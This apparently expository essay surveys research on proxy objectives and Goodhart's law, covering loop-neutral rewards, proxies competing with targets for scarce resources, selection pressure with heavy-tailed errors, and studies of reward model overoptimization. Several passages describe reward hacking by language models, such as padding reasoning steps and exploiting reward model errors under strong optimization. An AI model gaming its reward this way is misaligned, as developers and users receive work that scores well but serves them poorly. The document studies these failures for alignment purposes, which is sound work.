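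Some rewards for progress give an agent no net reward for standing still or going in circles. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for long visual tasks, considers a reward F(φ, ψ) for changing measured progress from φ to ψ. The reward is *loop-neutral* if it adds up to zero over every sequence that ends where it began. The paper proves that this holds exactly when F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h. With such a reward, an agent would gain reward once for climbing the ladder, get nothing for staying at the top, and lose whatever it had gained if it climbed back down. By contrast, Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 1998 experiment that earned rewards for steering a bicycle closer to a goal and learned to circle the goal without reaching it.

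Language models trained with rewards for individual reasoning steps have similar problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average score of the steps made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into too many sub-steps. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several studies found that models added correct but unnecessary steps, which wasted computation without making their answers more accurate. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that under two existing methods, the reward rose quickly while the text became repetitive and task performance declined. The paper's own method, which ties the reward for each step to the final outcome, avoided this.

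### Why a limited learner may need a proxy

A system doesn't always do best by pursuing the target directly. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The target was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and it planned as though its current observation included everything relevant about the world.

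With a reward only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.086 worms, compared with 60.51 when it moved at random. The researchers searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for doing things it had not done recently in the same place. The best combination put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, and with it the bird ate 408.70 worms. The bird rewarded only for eating, which was the target itself, got stuck because its model of the world predicted food where it had eaten before, whereas the novelty reward kept the bird searching.

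Hubinger and colleagues offer a general explanation for such results. Training can build in proxies that tend to promote the target, so the trained system doesn't have to work out what does. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, and pain is a much quicker guide. The explanation requires a fairly stable causal relationship between the proxy and the target, so it is a better defence of pain than of a preference for red doors.

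Even a useful proxy can have too much weight. In an earlier experiment, described in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an agent moved between food and water. Only eating counted towards the target, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. Out of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalized thirst. But the best penalty was just 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some of the other rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough. As in the three-state example, the means became harmful when its reward was too large compared with the reward for the end.

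These researchers chose their proxies by searching for rewards that served the target, and tested them in the same kinds of environment. Training selects a learned proxy in a similar way, but it doesn't select for how the proxy behaves after a distribution shift.

The benefit also depends on the learner's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared the worm-hunting bird with an agent that could keep track of which corridors it had already checked. That agent ate about 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the bird with the best novelty reward. The proxy helped the limited bird a lot, but didn't fully make up for its inability to keep track of the corridors.

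In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward, so the proxy made no difference. The proxy helped considerably at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, it could reach a worm from anywhere in the grid, so no proxy could do better than rewarding it only for eating. A proxy that helps by making up for a system's limits therefore needs checking again whenever the system improves.

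## Check whether proxy and target compete for the same resources

A learned proxy can harm its target without acting on it directly, because pursuing the proxy can use up resources the system needs to achieve the target. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned to polish desks that are already clean. Polishing does nothing to the floor, but if it drains the battery before the robot has mopped, the floor stays dirty.

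### How a budget turns indifference into conflict

Let the proxy x be the hours the robot spends polishing each night, and the target y be the hours it spends mopping. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which it rises fastest, which is (1, 0) for the proxy and (0, 1) for the target. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching components. If it is positive, moving along one quantity's gradient also raises the other, and if it is negative, doing so lowers the other. Here it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so more polishing does not change the hours spent mopping.

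Now suppose the battery lasts ten hours and the robot uses all of it, so that x + y = 10. The robot can then move only along this line. To keep just the part of a gradient that lies along the line, subtract the average of its two components from each of them:

- The proxy's gradient (1, 0) becomes (1/2, −1/2).
- The target's gradient (0, 1) becomes (−1/2, 1/2).

Their inner product is now −1/4 − 1/4 = −1/2, and they point in exactly opposite directions. Each extra hour of polishing leaves one less hour for mopping, although the robot still doesn't consider the floor.

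For example, a robot that polishes for 3 hours and mops for 4 has 3 hours of charge left. It can raise its polishing to 6 hours and still mop for 4. If it polishes for 8 hours, it can mop for only 2, and if it polishes for 10, it can't mop at all.

The battery limit doesn't force a trade-off between polishing and mopping while the robot has charge to spare. Even when the robot uses all its charge, the floor may still get enough mopping. If the floor needs only 2 hours, the robot can polish for the other 8. The robot may also run out of desks to polish, or a second robot with its own battery may do the mopping.

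A binding budget can also make a helpful proxy harmful. Suppose the owner puts some value on polished desks, so that the target is x + 3y. Its gradient is (1, 3), and the inner product with the proxy's gradient is 1, so polishing helps while there is spare charge. Along the budget line, the target's gradient becomes (−1, 1) and the inner product becomes −1, because an extra hour of polishing adds 1 to the target but displaces work worth 3. If the target were 3x + y, the same hour would add 3 and displace work worth 1, so polishing would still help. Under a binding budget, the proxy does harm when the activity it displaces is worth more to the target than the activity it promotes.

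The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* considers when a system is likely to face such a limit. It uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged it by the number it produced. In the post's simplified version, the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to run, because extra machines affect only the number, but a bad guide to which mould to use, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making each one smaller.

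If the factory had started with an absurdly large mould, shrinking it would have produced more nails of a better size. But a working factory has usually made the improvements it can make without making anything else worse. It is then at a Pareto optimum, where one measure can improve only if another gets worse. Making more nails from there must worsen some other measure, although the total value may still rise for a while if the factory was making too few nails to an unnecessarily high standard. A reply under the post points out that the proxy looks good because it rises with the target wherever there is slack. A system trained with plenty of slack can therefore learn a proxy that starts to do harm once resources are tight.

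### Time and probability as budgets

Some resources are always fully used. For example, the shares of time that an agent spends in different states always add up to 1. The agent that kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters collected fewer apples because it could have used those steps to move towards apples instead.

Marklund and colleagues use time shares to explain their three-state example, in which an agent stays at an undesirable means and never reaches the valuable end. They draw a triangle whose corners each stand for spending all the time in one state, so each policy is a point in the triangle. With the numbers used earlier, no policy can spend more than 1 step in 102 at the terminal goal, so the achievable points form a thin sliver along one side.

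The inner product of the true and proxy rewards is a reliable guide to whether the two rewards conflict only if the calculation includes every limit that binds. Projected onto the triangle, the two rewards point in almost the same direction, about 3 degrees apart, but this projection accounts only for the shares adding up to 1 and leaves out the limit on visits to the terminal goal. Along the edge of the sliver that runs from the best policy to the one that stays at the means, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

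Probability is another fixed total. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the probabilities of all its possible answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less so. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which answers gain. In their simplest case, training raises the model's internal score for an answer at a rate equal to

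probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward).

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 49%, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 50%. The average reward is 0.255. The best answer's score rises at a rate of about 0.007, while the mediocre answer's score rises at about 0.12, or 16 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay training for an arbitrarily long time in this way. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of 0 would help, because only the best answer would then have an above-average reward.

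The proof covers a single prompt and a simple type of model. Experiments also show that rewarding partly correct answers can slow learning if the model starts out much more likely to give those than fully correct ones. So a reward for partial success can compete with full success even if it ranks every answer correctly.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend the trade-off to any number of features. Their model has four parts:

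- A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. More of anything therefore uses up some of a shared allowance.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- A robot has a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. It keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

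They prove that if this process settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower it slightly. The proxy stays the same, and part of the shared allowance becomes free.
3. Use that part to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so that the proxy rises.
4. The robot could therefore have done better on the proxy, so it had not finished.

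Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimized it, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

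For example, suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, but the proxy is highest at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. If the system passes through (5, 5, 5, 5) on the way there, utility rises by 4 and then falls by almost 6.

The theorem requires a proxy that always rises with more of what it measures, and limited resources that every omitted attribute also uses. If an omitted attribute uses none of those resources, the robot has no reason to reduce it. As Neth points out, people don't have to value what the proxy measures, so the theorem also covers a proxy that merely correlated with the target in training.

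Reaching the lower bound may not be bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called *Compactness*. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Closed means that the set includes its edges, and bounded means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves utility at or below u if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

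An attribute's *sensitivity* is the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the shared allowance that increase uses. Compactness holds in the common situation where utility and use of the allowance are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute; each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows; and the allowance needed for each further unit of an attribute never approaches zero.

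Small gains in a proxy raise utility at first if the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot takes resources from the other attributes only to use them on the included ones. The proxy in the robot example fails the first condition. With the target x + 3y, it includes polishing, which has a sensitivity of 1, and omits mopping, which has a sensitivity of 3. Even when both conditions hold, the sensitivity of the included attributes falls as they grow, and eventually the resources would do more good elsewhere. A wasteful robot can do harm from the first step, since it may destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy.

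### When the final state is worse than the first

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimizing a proxy makes things worse.

Compactness is too weak a condition because the guarantee applies only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition holds in the earlier example of happiness and beauty, but the optimizer that started from (2, 2) still left people slightly better off because beauty could not fall below zero.

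Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below some level, the set in the definition contains every state that satisfies the cost constraint, including states with less and less of everything, without limit. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks all states in the same order. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends in the same corner as before, which is still worse than starting at (3, 3), yet Compactness no longer holds. This seems a decisive objection to using Compactness as a test for harm, since changing the scale on which utility is measured shouldn't affect whether people end up worse off.

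Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimums, so the resulting state can't be the best one for people, and the ideal proxy loss is positive. The condition fails when omitting features from the proxy loses no utility. In one of Neth's examples, the target is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. If neither feature can fall below zero, the target is highest when x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximizes the proxy.

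*Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds if some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than at the start. In the happiness and beauty example, the condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), because more happiness can make up for the loss of all beauty only when starting from (2, 2).

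Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that counts publications might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, because it states that losing all of some feature would be worse than the status quo. The theorem adds only that maximizing the proxy will eliminate that feature. The condition is still useful because people who know the situation can often check it. An office manager may not be able to write down a utility function, but can say whether the office would be worse off if nobody ever mopped the floor, however shiny the desks were.

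Both conditions concern only the long run, not how quickly the target falls or whether it rises first. Neth notes that predicting either would require assumptions about the path the optimizer takes. Outside events may prevent an omitted feature from reaching its minimum, and people may stop the optimizer or replace its proxy before then. So a proxy that satisfies Actual Balance can be harmless for as long as anyone uses it.

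### Substitutes and complements

Economists have studied the same problem in employees who do several tasks. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a private cost that depends on the combination. The employer pays for measured performance, and the worker adds effort to a task until the pay for a little more effort equals its cost. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

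As an illustration, suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours a week on basic skills, which tests measure, and t₂ hours on higher-order thinking, which they don't. Let the teacher's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂).

The tasks are substitutes if c is positive and complements if it is negative. The last term represents the satisfaction of teaching, which leads the teacher to do some of each task even without a bonus. In the table, m is set so that the teacher spends 4 hours on each task before the school offers a bonus of 3 per hour of basic skills.

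| Relationship between the tasks | Basic skills, before and after the bonus | Higher-order thinking, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (c = ½, m = 6) | 4 → 8 hours | 4 → 2 hours |
| Independent (c = 0, m = 4) | 4 → 7 hours | 4 → 4 hours |
| Complements (c = −½, m = 2) | 4 → 8 hours | 4 → 6 hours |

Suppose an hour of higher-order thinking is worth 3 to the school and an hour of basic skills is worth 1. Before the bonus, the teaching is worth 16. Afterwards it is worth 14 if the tasks are substitutes and 26 if they are complements, not counting the cost of the bonus.

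Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus has the same sign as B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task changes the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises. For the substitutes in the table, this is 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, so the school would do best to penalize high scores. If teachers could lower their pupils' scores at no cost to themselves, a penalty would only encourage them to do so, and the school would do best to offer neither a bonus nor a penalty.

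The extreme case is a builder remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If all the builder's effort comes from one pool and the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the builder will respond to any bonus for finishing on time by putting no effort into those qualities. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, even for a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

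Wang and Huang (2026) apply this theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. These systems have a finite amount of computation to divide among different qualities of their output. Wang and Huang prove that if an evaluation affects a system's behaviour but covers only some of those qualities, the system will put too little effort into the rest. They therefore describe reward hacking as inevitable.

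However, "too little" here means less than the ideal amount. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, and the value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation leads the system to weight one quality twice as heavily as the other, it will spend 8 units on one and 2 on the other. The total value is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split and 0 for no effort, so people lose some value to the distortion but are still much better off than without the system. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unmeasured quality can also benefit from effort on a measured one, as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

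A learned proxy can complement its target. A simulated bird that sought novelty used steps that it could have spent on other things, but seeking novelty made it much more likely to find a worm. Counting the resources a proxy uses will therefore overstate the harm if some of that use also serves the target.

### List what the proxy consumes

To check a particular proxy for competition, ask three things:

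1. What does the system use up when it pursues the proxy? Consider time, money, attention, matter and permissions.
2. Does the target need any of the same things, and is there enough for both?
3. Does anything stop the system from taking more for the proxy?

A coding agent that is supposed to produce reliable software might learn to write as many tests as it can. Extra tests take computing time, which may be plentiful, and the attention of the engineers who review the agent's work, which is probably scarce. If the engineers have ten hours a week for reviews and spend eight of them on redundant tests, they have two left for the changes that could break something. A list of only the agent's own resources would leave out the engineers' time.

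Matter is more important for robots, such as the one that might take soil from a potted plant to get more dust. Permissions are different because using one doesn't usually use it up. The exceptions are exclusive permissions, such as a lock that prevents anyone else from editing a file. A permission can also remove a limit on another resource. If the coding agent may rent more computers, it is no longer short of computing time, but it can now spend money the project needs for other things.

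The last question matters most when more resources always raise the proxy, even with diminishing returns. A robot whose proxy is the square root of its polishing hours gains less from each extra hour, but it will still polish all night if it has no other goal. If the proxy stops rising after 4 hours, the robot has no reason to polish for longer unless it is unsure whether it has reached the limit.

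If a proxy has no natural limit, people can impose one. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider which private activities an employer should allow at work, assuming that it is easier to ban an activity than to limit it. For example, an employer can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule that they may take up 2% of the day. They find that the decision depends on how much time workers would spend on an activity if it were allowed. Even if one activity is worth more than another for any given amount of time, it may be the better one to ban because workers would spend too long on it. The case for bans is also stronger when the employer can't measure the main job well. By the same reasoning, a team that can't easily measure its target has more reason to withhold a permission that the system needs only for its proxy.

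The system's abilities can also be a limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, restricting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, without changing its proxy.

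## Estimate how hard the proxy will be pushed

A flaw in a proxy may do no damage until something searches hard enough to find it. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The scores are accurate except for one kind of answer, a convincing fabrication, which turns up once in 10,000 answers and always gets the top score. If the model writes 4 answers, the user has a 0.04% chance of seeing a fabrication. With 1,000 answers the chance is about 10%, and with 60,000 it is 99.8%, although neither the model nor the reward model has changed.

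Picking the best of n answers is one of the simplest ways to apply optimization pressure. To compare it with training, researchers often use KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of a system's outputs have moved from their starting values. For the best of n answers, they calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. That comes to 0.64 for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once n is large, making it ten times larger adds only about 2.3.

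### When the error has nothing to do with the target

Let the proxy score U be the sum of the target V and an error X. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the formula for this case. With both averages at 0, the expected target at a proxy score of u is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

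Here the expected target is u/2, so it is 2 at a proxy score of 4. If the error's variance were 4, the expected target at that score would be only 0.8. In both cases, a higher score still means a higher expected target.

The score splits evenly between target and error because extreme values are so rare in a bell curve. A target of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a target of 0 with an error of 4, so a high score usually comes from two moderately large values rather than one huge value.

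A heavy-tailed error changes this. The table compares the bell-curve error with one whose probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Proxy score | Expected target, bell-curve error | Expected target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

An error of 100 is very unlikely, but a target value anywhere near 100 is far less likely. Almost every outcome with a score of 100 therefore has an ordinary target value and an error close to 100. Someone who compared the two proxies only at scores of 2 and 3 would have preferred the one that later fails.

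Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the expected target returns to its ordinary average as the required score rises, if V and X are independent and three further conditions hold:

- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as a single error does, because a huge sum nearly always comes from one huge error.
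- The target's tail is much lighter than the error's. For some p > 1, the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible next to the chance that X exceeds t.

Conversely, they prove that the expected target grows without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible next to the chance of an error above t. A bell-curve error meets the last condition.

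"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed case, in which selection loses its gains but does not push the expected target below its average. If the error is independent of the target and selection accepts every outcome above some score, this limit holds at any threshold, whatever the tails look like. An outcome with a higher target can pass with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to pass as one with a lower target.

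That average is taken over the outcomes the selection draws from, so it may differ from the baseline. When a language model chooses among its own answers, falling back to the average means it does no better than it would have without the selection. When an agent chooses among arbitrary changes to a power grid, the average change is probably much worse than leaving the grid alone, so even falling back to the average would be a disaster.

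El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be in this case. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, which a team might reasonably consider good, selecting fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real proxies come close to.

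### Staying close to the starting point is not always enough

Developers who train language models on human feedback often subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. For example, a model could behave exactly as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer whose proxy reward is too high by at least a million. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 1,000, but its answers would be no better on average. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, the KL divergence would be only about 0.035, much less than for picking the best of 4 answers.

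With a light-tailed error, answers like that are so rare that making them even this common would take a very large KL divergence. So it matters which kind of error real reward models have. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of them with 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched directly for text that the larger model would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

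This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The finding is also puzzling, because reward models do lead to worse results when training optimizes hard for their scores. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the target.

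### When bad outcomes get the large errors

In the fabricated-answer example, every large error occurs on a bad answer. If a fabrication is worse for the user than a typical answer, picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers is worse than picking one at random. Selecting by a threshold can cause this kind of active harm only if the error and the target are statistically dependent.

Dependence between the error and the target can cause problems even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the target. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 when the target is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

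But only mediocre outcomes can reach a high score through error. An outcome with no error reaches a score of 10 about once in 10²³ tries, while a mediocre outcome with a large error gets there about once in 2 million. Strong selection therefore finds mediocre outcomes, and the expected target settles at 1. The limit is 1, rather than the 0 given by Kwa and colleagues, because the mediocre outcomes closest to 1 need the least error to reach a high score. If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, independently of the target, the expected target would be a fifth of the score and would keep rising. Making the proxy more accurate for the best and worst outcomes has therefore made it less useful under strong selection.

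A small change to this example makes the proxy harmful. If the error has a variance of 4 only when the target is between −3 and −2, strong selection will drive the expected target to about −2, far below its average of 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected target can even fall without limit as selection becomes stronger. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heavier when the target is lower.

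They also simulated a simple recommender system and chose among 100,000 versions of it by estimating how satisfied a user would be with each. The estimate was wrong only about how far the user's tastes would drift towards what the system had already shown them. Estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest estimate had a true score of 986, while the best version scored 56,539. Tests on past data are likely to miss this kind of error, because the data was collected before the new system could change anyone's tastes.

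Majka and El-Mhamdi take up the general question of what happens without independence. They sort the possible outcomes by what further selection does to the expected target:

- In the *benign* form of Goodhart's law, described earlier, the expected target keeps rising.
- In the *weak* form, further selection stops helping.
- In the *strong* form, further selection makes the target worse.

Papers use these terms differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the strong form of Goodhart's law by a negative correlation among the top scores, and they count the bell-curve case as very weak rather than benign.

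Majka and El-Mhamdi work through two cases in which the target and the error are dependent. In the first, the two jointly follow a bell curve, and Goodhart's law stays benign. This makes sense for a learned proxy, which rose with the target in training. Each extra point of proxy score changes the expected target by the same amount, so the expected target keeps rising at extreme scores. In the second case, the target follows an exponential distribution and the error follows a heavier-tailed power law, and Goodhart's law takes its strong form. Surprisingly, the damage is greater when the error's tail is lighter. This one example shows that when error and target are dependent, proxies can't be ranked by danger from tail weight alone.

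### What happened when researchers pushed reward models

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder against a proxy. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

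The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

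The formulas also imply a distance at which the gold score falls back to its starting level, which matters more for judging harm than the peak does. For the best of n answers, this happens at twice the value of d at the peak, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 answers, for example, the gain would not disappear until about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that optimizing a proxy well past the peak can still leave the gold score higher than not optimizing at all.

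Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores and had smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

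*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argues that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in gold score, since the score would then keep rising forever. The paper attributes the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. It also notes that KL divergence isn't a comparable measure of optimization pressure across methods, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. The paper assumes that its models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can.

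Later work has extended these results and revised some of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

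The effect of the amount of data is also clearer now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which answers have independent bell-curve rewards and the proxy learns only from M comparisons. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Pushing K far beyond the logarithm can't add anything to this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n selection also grows with a logarithm, ten times as many comparisons support choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. But the achievable gain grows very slowly. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, doubling the gain available from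 1,000 comparisons would take trillions of them.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M in every setting they tried. Log M itself fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the score rises slowly with M.

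The finding that the language model's size hardly matters has held up less well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that reason before judging. The largest language model reached the highest peak but started to decline around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. The cause is unclear, and larger models did better when the reward models answered without reasoning. Still, when a model is replaced with a more capable one, the old stopping point may no longer be safe.

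*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may rise and then fall as the proxy is optimized harder, but may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The paper gives the simple example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so no amount of selection does harm.

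### Why the true reward can turn downwards

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward in different proportions. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the pressure on the proxy increased. That figure counts any drop from the peak, so it doesn't show how often the agents ended up worse than they started.

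Their explanation is geometric, like the triangle of time shares described earlier. Each policy is again a point, which here records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in which the reward rises fastest. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too.
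2. The agent reaches a face of the shape and can't go any further in that direction.
3. It turns and moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may raise or lower the true reward.
4. It reaches further faces and turns again, until the proxy can't rise any more.

The true reward may start to fall at any turn. The risk grows with each turn, because each new direction raises the proxy more slowly than the last and so lies at a wider angle to the proxy's direction.

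If we know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's, this suggests stopping when the proxy's rate of improvement per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. When the agent moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy improves at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward could be falling once φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy is improving at less than half its maximum rate.

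The cleaning robot has a ten-hour battery, and its proxy x is the hours it spends polishing. While the robot has spare charge, the proxy can rise at the fastest possible rate. Once the robot reaches the battery limit, the proxy rises at 0.71 times that rate. If the target is x + 3y, where y is the hours of mopping, the angle θ is about 72 degrees and sin θ is 0.95, which is more than 0.71, so the robot should stop as soon as it reaches the limit. If the target is 3x + y, θ is about 18 degrees and sin θ is 0.32, which is less than 0.71, so it can continue. Both results agree with the earlier calculation, in which polishing beyond the limit lowered the first target and raised the second.

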